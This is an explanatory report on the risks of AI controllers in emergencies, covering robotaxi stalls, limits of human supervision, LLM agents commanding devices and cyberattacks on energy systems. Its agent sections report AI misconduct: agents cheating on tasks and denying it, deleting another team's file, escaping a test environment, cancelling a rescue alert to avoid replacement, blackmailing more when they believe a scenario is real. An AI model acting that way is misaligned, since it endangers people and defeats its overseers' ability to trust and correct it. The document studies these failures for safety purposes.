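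A large disaster could easily cut network connections and overwhelm human operators at the same time. The San Francisco blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo attributes its delays to a backlog of requests to human operators. After an earthquake, some cars might lose their connection while the rest filled the queue with requests. Each disconnected car could then block several others that were still connected.

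### When stopping is unsafe

Automated vehicles are designed to enter a minimal risk condition, a stopped or reduced state, when they cannot safely continue. Stopping often ends the danger for a single car on a quiet street, but despite the name, a car that stops in the fast lane of a ring road may be in more danger than it was while moving.

Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the industry standard that sorts driving automation into levels, needs a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may depend on a person to take over. Smith would classify a car by what it does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it belongs in level 4. If it just pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would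 not, level 3 is arguably the better label.

The label matters because a level 3 car has someone in the driver's seat, whereas the robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan had nobody. If a driverless car needs outside help to get out of a traffic lane, its safety depends on the network and on the length of the queue for that help.

Caution that makes sense for each car can also do more harm than good across the city. If a car crossing a dark junction without confirmation has a serious crash once in a million crossings, confirmation could prevent at most 0.007 expected crashes over 7,000 crossings. If a 40-minute delay raises an ambulance patient's risk of death by one percentage point, one such delay adds 0.01 expected deaths, more than the confirmation requests could have prevented. Both risks are invented, and a higher crash rate would reverse the result. But a company that tests its cars one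 at a time will measure the crashes and not the ambulance's delay.

In another incident in San Francisco, a storm flooded the streets on 18 November 2026. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several Waymos stopped and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), which collects local reporting, describes a car that halted in one of the few passable lanes of Oak Street, so other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around it. It also reports that a passenger on Fell Street spoke to three specialists, who needed half an hour to move her car to the right-hand lane. Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic signals after the blackout, but that did little to help them on flooded roads.

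A device's default response to a lost connection can make an emergency worse. A drainage pump that shuts down lets the water rise, and a drone that hovers while it waits for instructions drains its battery. Closing a gas valve is usually right, but closing a valve on a water main may leave firefighters without pressure. San Francisco's filing describes the worst case for robotaxis, an earthquake in which stopped cars block evacuation routes while gas leaks start fires.

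### How much time a supervisor has

The usual safeguard against an unreliable AI controller is to put a person in charge of it. How much that person can do depends first on how much time they have.

| Time available | Example | What a person can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds | The Spanish grid lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco 24 seconds after the first major loss of generation | Set the automatic responses beforehand |
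| Minutes | A robotaxi waits at a dark junction, or a control centre decides whether to shut off gas to a block | Approve or reject single commands, if there are few of them |
| Hours | A company decides whether to run its fleet during a forecast storm, or a utility decides which circuits to protect from power cuts | Question the plan, call other organisations and change the priorities |

Many proposals for human oversight fall into the middle row, where the supervisor has enough time to appear useful but not enough to check every command properly. Suppose the imagined city's AI controller proposes 100 commands in the 20 minutes after an earthquake, and a proper check takes one minute. One supervisor can check 20 of them. If five of the 100 are wrong and look no different from the rest, the supervisor will come across one on average, and the other four will go through. Checking all 100 in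 time would take five supervisors, or one supervisor spending only 12 seconds on each command. The AI may be unable to flag the wrong commands for review, because it could be as overconfident as the image models were under heavy cloud.

Supervisors with more time still need good information. Waymo had almost an hour between the rise in requests and its decision to suspend rides. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its managers told the March hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. The decision to suspend rides required someone to watch the whole fleet, because an assistant who saw only one car's request would have had no reason to stop the service.

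Waymo handled the next storm better. On 23 November 2026, five days after the floods, the company and the mayor announced a pause in Bay Area service before the bad weather arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The forecast gave people time to make that decision, but an earthquake would not.

### Automation bias

A supervisor with enough time may still approve a bad command. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow advice that other evidence contradicts.

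In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, 65% of the responses followed it, even though the gauges were accurate and in plain view. The aid was simple automation and the participants were not professionals, so the study is only an analogy for experienced operators supervising an AI.

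Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced readers fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists were not responding to an emergency, and a radiologist who is unsure can normally ask a colleague or come back to a scan later. A dispatcher with a queue of gas valve commands to approve would have less chance to do so.

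*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a simulated emergency. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, performing badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes, although they could have left by the door they had come in through. In a small follow-up, most people did not choose that door even when the robot pointed them to a dark room with no visible exit. Participants may have guessed that the fire was staged and gone along with the experiment. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that people will stop relying on a machine after seeing it fail.

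Asking a person for confirmation can also introduce errors that the AI would not have made alone. Senator Markey's report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company in the survey had said its software would ignore dangerous advice, but here the software accepted it. One case can't show how often this happens, but a tired assistant with a long queue is probably more likely to give a wrong answer.

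Supervisors still catch some errors that would otherwise go through. In the radiology study, the most experienced readers classified nearly half of the scans correctly when the AI's advice was wrong. But a safety case that counts the supervisor as an independent second check is too optimistic. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and a person working alone misses 5% of errors, treating the two as independent gives one uncaught error in 2,000 commands. If the person instead accepts half of the AI's wrong commands, the rate is one in 200.

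### Skills that fade without practice

Backup plans often assume that people can take over when the AI fails. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this is difficult. Automation leaves operators the rare and difficult cases but takes over the routine work that keeps up their skills, so they get less practice as the system improves.

The clearest evidence about AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics began using AI to find growths called adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced,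 and the drop appeared within months.

Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced or switched off. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

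A city that automates its gas valves should therefore worry more about whether anyone can work out which valves to close than about whether its crews can still turn one by hand. Working that out means estimating damage from scattered reports, which is the task the AI would have taken over. Staff could practise it in drills with the AI switched off, but drills take time, and a city that automates to save labour will be tempted to cut them. A robotaxi has no driver to keep in practice, so first responders have to drive it when it cannot drive itself. San Francisco's emergency director told the hearing that this can delay help for people in life-or-death situations.

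### The Hawaii missile alert

Human control can fail even when no AI is involved. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. According to the investigation by the US Federal Communications Commission, a supervisor had started an unannounced drill at a change of shift. The recorded message contained the word "exercise", but also the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer believed the attack was real, chose the live alert, and confirmed his choice when the software prompted him.

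That confirmation was an approval step much like those designers propose for AI controllers. It could have caught an accidental click but not a sincere mistake, because the officer answered it from the same false belief that had led him to send the alert. A second person or an independent signal from the military would have been a better check. The other officers on duty knew it was a drill, and the agency later required two people to send an alert.

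The agency's staff knew within minutes that the warning was false, but the correction did not reach phones until 8:45 a.m., 38 minutes after the alert. That was almost twice the roughly 20 minutes that officials had estimated a missile from North Korea would take to arrive. The staff had no prepared message for a false alarm and no procedure for sending one, so they had to work out both while people across the islands were looking for shelter.

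## Errors and misconduct by language-model agents that control devices

When Hawaii sent a false missile alert in 2018, it had no correction ready to send. A language-model agent could have drafted one in seconds, but the same flexibility lets an agent write a device command that no engineer has tested. The command may be a mistake, or the agent may take a harmful shortcut and leave it out of its report.

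### From an instruction to a command

*LLMind 2.0* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a person direct many different machines with one sentence. In the paper's main example, a warehouse manager asks whether the shelves have any free space, and mobile robots from several manufacturers go to check.

A large language model, GPT-4, coordinates the robots by dividing the request into subtasks and sending each one to a robot in plain English. Each robot has its own agent, built on language models small enough for cheap hardware. The agent compares the subtask with descriptions of the robot's functions and picks the closest match. A model trained for the purpose then extracts the values that function needs. For an air conditioner, a request for 26 degrees and fan level 2 becomes the pair (26, 2). Another small model reads the relevant part of the device's manual and writes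 code that calls the function with those values. The coordinator regularly polls every agent for its device's condition, settings and progress.

Du and colleagues simulated the warehouse task 1,000 times, and in 33 runs the system failed to produce correct code for every robot. An agent chose the wrong function in one of those runs, extracted wrong values in 23 and wrote faulty code in nine. The value-extracting model had made no mistakes in an earlier test on functions that GPT-4 had invented. Du and colleagues think the robots' functions differed from the invented ones, which would make the extraction errors a case of distribution shift.

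The 3.3% failure rate comes from runs that used only four robots on average, which is roughly one failure for every 120 robots. If the imagined city's controller sent instructions to 100 devices with the same failure rate per device, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 56%. Better models would lower that chance. In the same study, larger versions of the small model made fewer coding errors but took longer to respond.

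This is direct evidence about AI that commands devices, but the success rate measures only whether the code is correct, and a robot running correct code can still hit a shelf.

### Where the process can break

An agent can act on wrong information about its devices. LLMind's coordinator waits a limited time for reports, then acts on those it has, so that one broken robot can't freeze the whole system. After an earthquake, the missing reports may be the ones from the worst-hit streets. Losing the connection can also leave a device agent with outdated goals. In Sevinç and colleagues' proposed architecture, agents that lose contact with the cloud keep following the last policies they received. A pump agent ordered to save electricity would keep doing so during a flood if it lost contact before the order changed.

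Ambiguous instructions are harder for a program to catch. "Reduce the flow to 30" could mean 30% or 30 litres a second. In a trial of LLMind on Wi-Fi equipment, one function expected the logarithm of a setting, so an agent that entered the setting itself would have been far off. Wei, Hu and colleagues warn in *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (2025) that language models have rarely been trained on sensor data and may make false statements about it. They add that a model that only answers prompts can't collect missing information. An agent with tools can query another sensor, but only if it notices that something is missing.

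An agent can issue a command that the device doesn't allow. Du and colleagues give the example subtask of turning a robot's camera to 30 degrees, but their sample manual allows only angles between 45 and 135. The coordinator could easily make this mistake because it receives only a short description of each function, while the device agent has the full manual. The camera function would reject 30 degrees and return an error, but it would accept 50 degrees even if the right angle was 130. Wrong values were the most common failure in the warehouse, and many wrong values are valid commands. Sevinç and colleagues include a separate check on every command in their design, but to catch these errors it would need to test more than whether a value is within the device's permitted range.

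An agent can also skip a valid command. Each LLMind agent keeps only one subtask waiting, and a newer subtask replaces it. Du and colleagues chose this rule to avoid carrying out old instructions twice. The rule works if the newer instruction accounts for the older one. If a busy valve agent has "close the valve" waiting and then receives "report the pressure", the agent drops the command to close, and the valve stays open unless the coordinator notices and sends the command again.

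Finally, an agent can misreport whether a command worked. LLMind logs a success once the function has returned a result and the agent has finished its clean-up steps. That shows that the software ran, but the gas may still be flowing, as it was behind eleven of Tokyo's fourteen closed governors in 2011. LLMind also logs a failure if the device takes too long to answer, so a slow valve might close after the failure is logged. If the agent then repeats the command, closing a valve again does no harm, but a second command to cut a district's power by 10 MW brings the total cut to 20 MW.

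### Agents that cheat

An agent may also report success after reward hacking, which is AI researchers' term for satisfying the check on a task without properly doing the task. For example, if a city scored an agent on how few alarms were open, the agent could get a perfect score by switching the alarms off.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary computer tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team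 was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the range of uncertainty runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance. They also appear within one company's products, since Google makes both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A city that bought an agent would therefore need to test it again whenever the supplier changed the model underneath. (Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but also sells private ones to AI developers.)

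Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating overall but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Without any warning, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so a buyer who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated their skill.

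Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable way to check its work. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. To check whether a pump is running, an operator should read a flow meter that the agent can't alter.

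In July 2026, OpenAI agents cheating on a cybersecurity test escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to cheat the scoring. The online catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone. These counts can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

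### Noticing a hazard and acting on it

An agent told to restore power to a street where sensors report leaking gas might switch the power on because it doesn't connect the gas with the risk of a spark. Or it might mention the risk in its written reasoning and switch the power on anyway, because its task was to restore power. The damage is the same in both cases, but better data and training may help an agent that misses the hazard, while one that notices it and carries on needs different priorities or a clear duty to stop.

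Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested an extreme case of the second failure in June 2025. In its study *Agentic misalignment*, each model played an AI agent at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. The agent learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it with a model that had different goals. The executive then became trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, which triggered an automatic alert to the emergency services.

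In a scenario that Anthropic ran 100 times with each model, the agent could cancel alerts, a power intended for drills and false alarms. It was instructed to use that power only when certain that an alarm was false, and warned that cancelling could affect people's safety. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94% of runs, Claude Sonnet 3.6 in 93%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90%, Grok 3 Beta in 85%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 83%, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, GPT-4.1 in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in about zero.

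The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood the danger. In one run, GPT-4.5 reasoned that it had to stop the dispatch so that the executive would not be rescued and the replacement would not go ahead. To exclude models that were likely to have misunderstood the scenario, Anthropic also ran a version in which the agent had no conflict with the executive, and left out any model that cancelled more than 1% of those alerts. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of motive, but the excluded models also matter to an emergency service, because a model that cancels a real alert by mistake still leaves the person without help.

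Anthropic calls the scene "extremely contrived", and the software developer Simon Willison made the same objection. No sensible company would give one agent both a motive to remove an executive and the power to block his rescue. Anthropic also designed its scenarios so that harm appeared to be the agent's only way to reach its goal. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, took the results more seriously, but its conclusion that current models have "virtually no hard red lines" is too strong even for the models of 2025. One of the ten models almost never cancelled the alert, and another did so in only 7% of runs.

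The objection is a good reason not to treat 94% as a forecast. It is a weaker reason to rely on written prohibitions, because most of the agents broke a clear one in more than half of their runs. Conflicts between an agent's goal and a person's new plan are also less unusual than a lethal server room. For example, a controller ordered to keep a hospital's power on might have to accept an official's decision to cut it. In related scenarios involving blackmail and leaked documents, Anthropic found that either a goal conflict or a threat of replacement could be enough to produce misconduct, and it found almost none when neither was present.

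All ten models are well behind those of late 2026, so their rates can't be used as estimates for current agents. Gray Swan's scores are more recent, but they measure cheating on everyday tasks. A model that seldom cheats on those tasks could still behave badly in a rare conflict where a person's life is at stake.

### Agents in teams

LLMind gives each device agent a narrow job. Du and colleagues consider this an advantage because writing code for one robot is easier than writing it for ten. The drawback is that no device agent looks at the whole plan. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that a similar division of labour can make a team of agents less safe than one agent working alone.

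In the main experiment, Claude agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

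No software could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The final test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating 14 patients and discharging the other 86 costs $99,000, and one more treatment would exceed the budget, so software that stayed within it could catch at most half of the cases. Catching 95% would require treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients and saving money, much as an allocation controller does.

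With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second experiment, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how safe a team will be by testing one agent alone or by testing the team on a different task.

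Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete software, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. These records show whether the agents failed to notice a hazard or noticed it and failed to act.

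| Difference in the share of sepsis cases caught | Single agent's lead over the team |
| --- | --- |
| Before any adjustment | 24.1 points |
| After adjusting for whether an agent tested the software | 18.4 points |
| After also adjusting for whether an agent noticed harm | 16.8 points |
| After also adjusting for whether an agent tried a fix | 3.9 points |

Failing to test or notice accounts for 7.3 points, about 30% of the gap. Failing to attempt a fix accounts for another 12.9 points, more than half of the gap. Teams often knew about the harm and did not try to fix it. These shares are approximate because they depend on the order of the adjustments, and because the model that read the transcripts had information about how each run ended. For the news recommender, the link between these behaviours and safety was weaker.

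It is often good for an agent to stay within its assigned task. A thermostat agent, for example, should not open gas valves on its own initiative. But when several tasks combine to cause harm, that harm may not be any agent's responsibility.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, asking the reviewers to focus on safety, and telling every agent that it was responsible for the whole system. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what the finished system had to do to be safe and name one agent as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the work. This brought teams back to about the level of single agents in the sepsis task, but teams of Opus 4.6 agents were still 8 points behind in the recommender task.

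In the imagined city, a safety lead could compare the power and gas plans and notice that the power plan would cut a feeder that supplied a compressor. It would need both companies' data and the authority to stop the command. But with that authority, a mistake by the lead, or false instructions that an attacker planted in its data, could affect every system at once.

Agents can also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

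A shared log could turn one agent's shortcut into a common-cause failure. For example, a pump agent might clear a fault by raising the alarm threshold and record the fix in a log that all the pump agents read. Other agents may then copy the fix, leaving pumps across the city without their warnings. An engineer who finds the shortcut should reverse it and remove it from the log, because agents may copy it even if it is marked as forbidden.

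### Testing an agent before a disaster

None of these tests shows how often an agent would injure people or damage equipment in a real disaster. The agents mostly wrote code and messages, and nobody's gas, power or rescue depended on the result. LLMind's trial on real equipment used two computers on a Wi-Fi network and simulated an emergency with interference from a microwave oven. One computer's agent reported the interference, and the coordinator successfully switched the other computer to a clear frequency. But the sensors worked, the coordinator stayed in contact, and a mistake would only have delayed some images.

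A city could get closer to an answer by connecting its agent to a simulator and running earthquakes with broken sensors, late reports and conflicting orders. The testers should record separately whether the agent noticed each hazard, whether it acted, and whether its report was true. They would also need a lot of runs. If an agent does nothing harmful in n independent runs, the highest harm rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about

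3/n

An agent that takes no harmful action in 300 simulated earthquakes could still take one in as many as 1% of such earthquakes. That limit applies only to the kinds of earthquake in the simulator.

Agents may also behave better in a drill than in an emergency. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive, and asked it to consider whether the scenario was a test before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was a test, and in 55.1% of those in which it stated that the scenario was real. A model's stated view may not drive its behaviour, and this was an older model in an artificial scenario. Still, testers who simulate an earthquake should make the data look as much like a city's real data as they can, so that the agent has few clues that the earthquake is not real.

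## Attacks that seize devices or their control network

An AI controller that performs well in every drill can still cause harm if an attacker takes over the devices it commands. Operators have already installed the motors and networks that operate valves, pumps and switches remotely, so an intruder with a working password doesn't need to build anything. Many devices cannot verify that a valid command came from the operator.

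### What an attacker gains from remote control

How many devices an attacker can control depends on which password they have. Suppose a city has 2,000 remotely controlled gas valves. An attacker with the password for one valve can close only that valve, but an attacker with the password for the AI controller's account can close all 2,000, using commands that look exactly like the controller's own. The attacker could instead destroy the control link to the valves, which would force the city to send people to operate them by hand.

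Losing the control link could be disastrous after an earthquake, even if it might do little harm on an ordinary day. Tokyo Gas can shut off gas remotely in ten minutes but needed 40 hours when staff drove to the sites, so an attacker who cut such a link after an earthquake could leave broken pipes leaking for more than a day longer.

A disaster also uses up spare capacity, so an attack that a power grid could absorb in a mild week might cause power cuts. During a heatwave in August 2026, Poland's grid operator invoked emergency powers to secure its supply for the third time that summer, after using them only twice in the previous eight years, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland invokes emergency grid capacity powers for second time in three days* (2026).

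Attackers may break in long before they do any damage, so they can often choose when to attack. During a storm, operators expect equipment to fail and may mistake an attack for weather damage. An AI controller trained on past storms could make the same mistake and keep sending commands to devices that the attacker controls.

### The attacks on Poland's energy system

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant in Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which the national cybersecurity team published in January 2026, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* added a smaller heat plant to the known targets. None of the damaged equipment was an AI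 controller, so the case is only an analogy for attacks on AI-controlled infrastructure.

Attackers cut contact between at least 30 wind and solar sites and the companies that run the local grids. Each site has a substation where a small computer sends readings to the grid company and receives its commands. The attackers got in through remote-access equipment that required a password but no second proof of identity. Many devices behind it still had their factory passwords. They then disabled the computers, so the grid companies lost remote control, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating.

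The large heat plant supplies almost 500,000 customers. Intruders had been in its network at times since the spring of 2025, studying its industrial systems and stealing passwords. On 29 December they tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, but the plant's security software blocked it.

The attackers had more success at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They reached it through a wind farm on the same private mobile network. Grid companies often use such networks, which are separate from the internet, to connect remote sites, but this one let any connected device contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, but found that the same configuration is common in Poland. The attackers stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators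 reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups.

| Target | Damage and loss of control | Supply to customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 30 wind and solar sites | Disabled control computers and communication devices; grid companies lost remote control | Generation continued |
| Large heat plant, almost 500,000 customers | Stolen data; security software blocked the wiper | Heat supply continued |
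| Smaller heat plant, about 50,000 residents | Locked controllers; turbine and water treatment stopped for a short time | Heat and electricity supply continued |

CERT Polska found that the attackers could have disrupted generation at the 30 sites, but that losing all of them would not have destabilised the grid at the time. Poland's Digital Affairs Minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the incident came "very close to a blackout", as Antoniuk reports in *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. CERT Polska's finding is more convincing because it draws on an analysis of the capacity that would have been lost. However, that analysis applies only to conditions in late December, and the same loss might matter more during a heatwave with few reserves.

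The smaller plant's response shows how hard it can be to recognise an attack. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so staff at first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their records. Using an AI controller to restart failed equipment would involve the same trade-off between restoring service and preserving evidence. The controller could also repeatedly restart a turbine that an intruder was still able to stop.

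CERT Polska recommends blocking unnecessary contact between devices, treating private mobile networks as no safer than the internet, and changing factory passwords. It also wants operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. It recognised the attack on the smaller plant only because it already knew about the others.

In another Polish case, intruders broke into a hydropower plant in May 2025 but failed to gain full control because the plant was not running, according to the Odessa Journal. They tried again in August while it was operating, and the turbine fluctuated in speed and then stopped.

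### Alarms that no longer work

An attack that leaves the equipment running can be more dangerous than one that stops it. From at least March 2026, a group linked to Iran tampered with industrial controllers at US water, energy and local government sites. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) reports that the attackers changed the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. At one site they left the normal program in place but added code that overrode its safety limits. A few of the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses.

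An AI controller can treat a device's silence as a warning sign, but it gets no such warning when the device sends false normal readings. Such tampering could also defeat a safety filter, a separate and simpler check that blocks AI commands that fall outside a defined safe range. The filter protects people only if an intruder who controls the AI can't also rewrite the filter. For some controllers, the agencies recommend setting a physical switch on the device to "run", which prevents remote changes to the program. Staff then have to visit the site to make legitimate changes, which could be slow in a disaster.

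### Hijacked appliances and the power grid

In a load-altering attack, someone disturbs the power grid by switching many electrical devices together through a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. Soltan, Mittal and Poor studied how an attacker could use a botnet of appliances such as air conditioners and water heaters. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) summarises their findings that sudden changes in demand could destabilise the grid's frequency and cause power lines to fail across a wide area. When an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to other lines and may overload those too.

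Only some of the demand is open to attack. In the model used in *Analysis of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2022), demand at one point on the grid after an attack is

(1 − ν)P + (1 + η)νP

Here P is normal demand, ν is the share of it that the attacker can change, and η runs from −1, when the attacker switches all of that share off, to 1, when the attacker doubles that share. If a district uses 1,000 MW and the attacker controls 5% of that, the attacker can set demand anywhere from 950 to 1,050 MW.

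The number of devices an attacker controls also limits the size of the attack. The Mirai botnet controlled up to 600,000 IoT devices, according to *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021). Suppose an attacker controlled 600,000 air conditioners of 2 kW each on the 50,000 MVA grid from the earlier frequency example, and 40% of them were running. Switching on the other 360,000 would add 720 MW of load, and the frequency would initially fall by 0.09 hertz per second. Switching off the 240,000 already running would remove only 480 MW.

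Mirai mostly hijacked cameras and routers, which use little power and were scattered around the world. It would be much harder to take over 600,000 air conditioners on one grid by breaking into homes separately. A company that runs a large demand-response programme can already control many such devices through one system, so that system would be a more valuable target than household passwords.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in 2019 that the grid's own protections limit the damage. The disagreement is narrower than it may appear. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes the resulting view that load shedding can prevent a large blackout, but an attack could still split the grid into parts or force deliberate power cuts. That outcome is a success for a grid operator, but it can endanger someone on a ventilator in a district that loses power.

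The reply is also less reassuring in a disaster than on an ordinary day. If a storm has already triggered the first steps of load shedding, the relays have less demand left to cut. The same attack would also change the grid's frequency faster when inertia is low, a condition that *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions* (2022) examines for the pandemic.

The 2020 analysis also covers attackers who repeatedly change the demand from hijacked devices. This can do more damage than one sudden change, much as well-timed pushes make a swing go higher.

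Newer devices give an attacker control of more electrical power with each compromised password. Researchers have found security flaws in solar inverters and car chargers, and home batteries are increasingly reachable over the internet too. A battery that switches from charging at 5 kW to supplying 5 kW shifts the balance of supply and demand by 10 kW, as much as five of the air conditioners. Some inverters can also raise or lower the local voltage. The Iberian blackout showed that frequency-based load shedding may not stop a voltage collapse, so the 2019 argument probably applies less well to these devices.

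An attacker may be able to cause a power shortfall without switching any devices. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (2023), which draws on records from honeypots (decoy systems that attract and record attacks), warns that flooding a control system with traffic could stop a utility from using demand response. A utility counting on it for a 300 MW reduction in load would then be 300 MW short.

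*Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024) lists the usual defences, including software updates, new passwords and better intrusion detection. Manufacturers could also give each appliance a random delay of a few minutes, so that no command could switch them all in the same second. But delayed devices can't help the grid when it needs a response within seconds. No attacker appears to have caused a blackout with hijacked appliances, and the evidence for this danger comes from simulations.

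### False alarms and hijacked robots

An attacker can also set off a false alarm. Late on 7 April 2017, someone triggered all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas, Texas, which sounded repeatedly for about an hour and a half. The city's emergency line received more than 4,400 calls that night, and some callers waited several minutes for an answer. City officials said the intruder had used a radio signal, and the city later added encryption.

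The sirens were simple devices without AI, and the noise was mostly a nuisance. The greater risk was that someone with a real emergency would be stuck behind thousands of callers asking about the sirens. Staff also had to switch the system off to silence it, which left Dallas without working sirens until they turned it back on. An attacker who set off the sirens shortly before a real tornado could leave the city without a warning.

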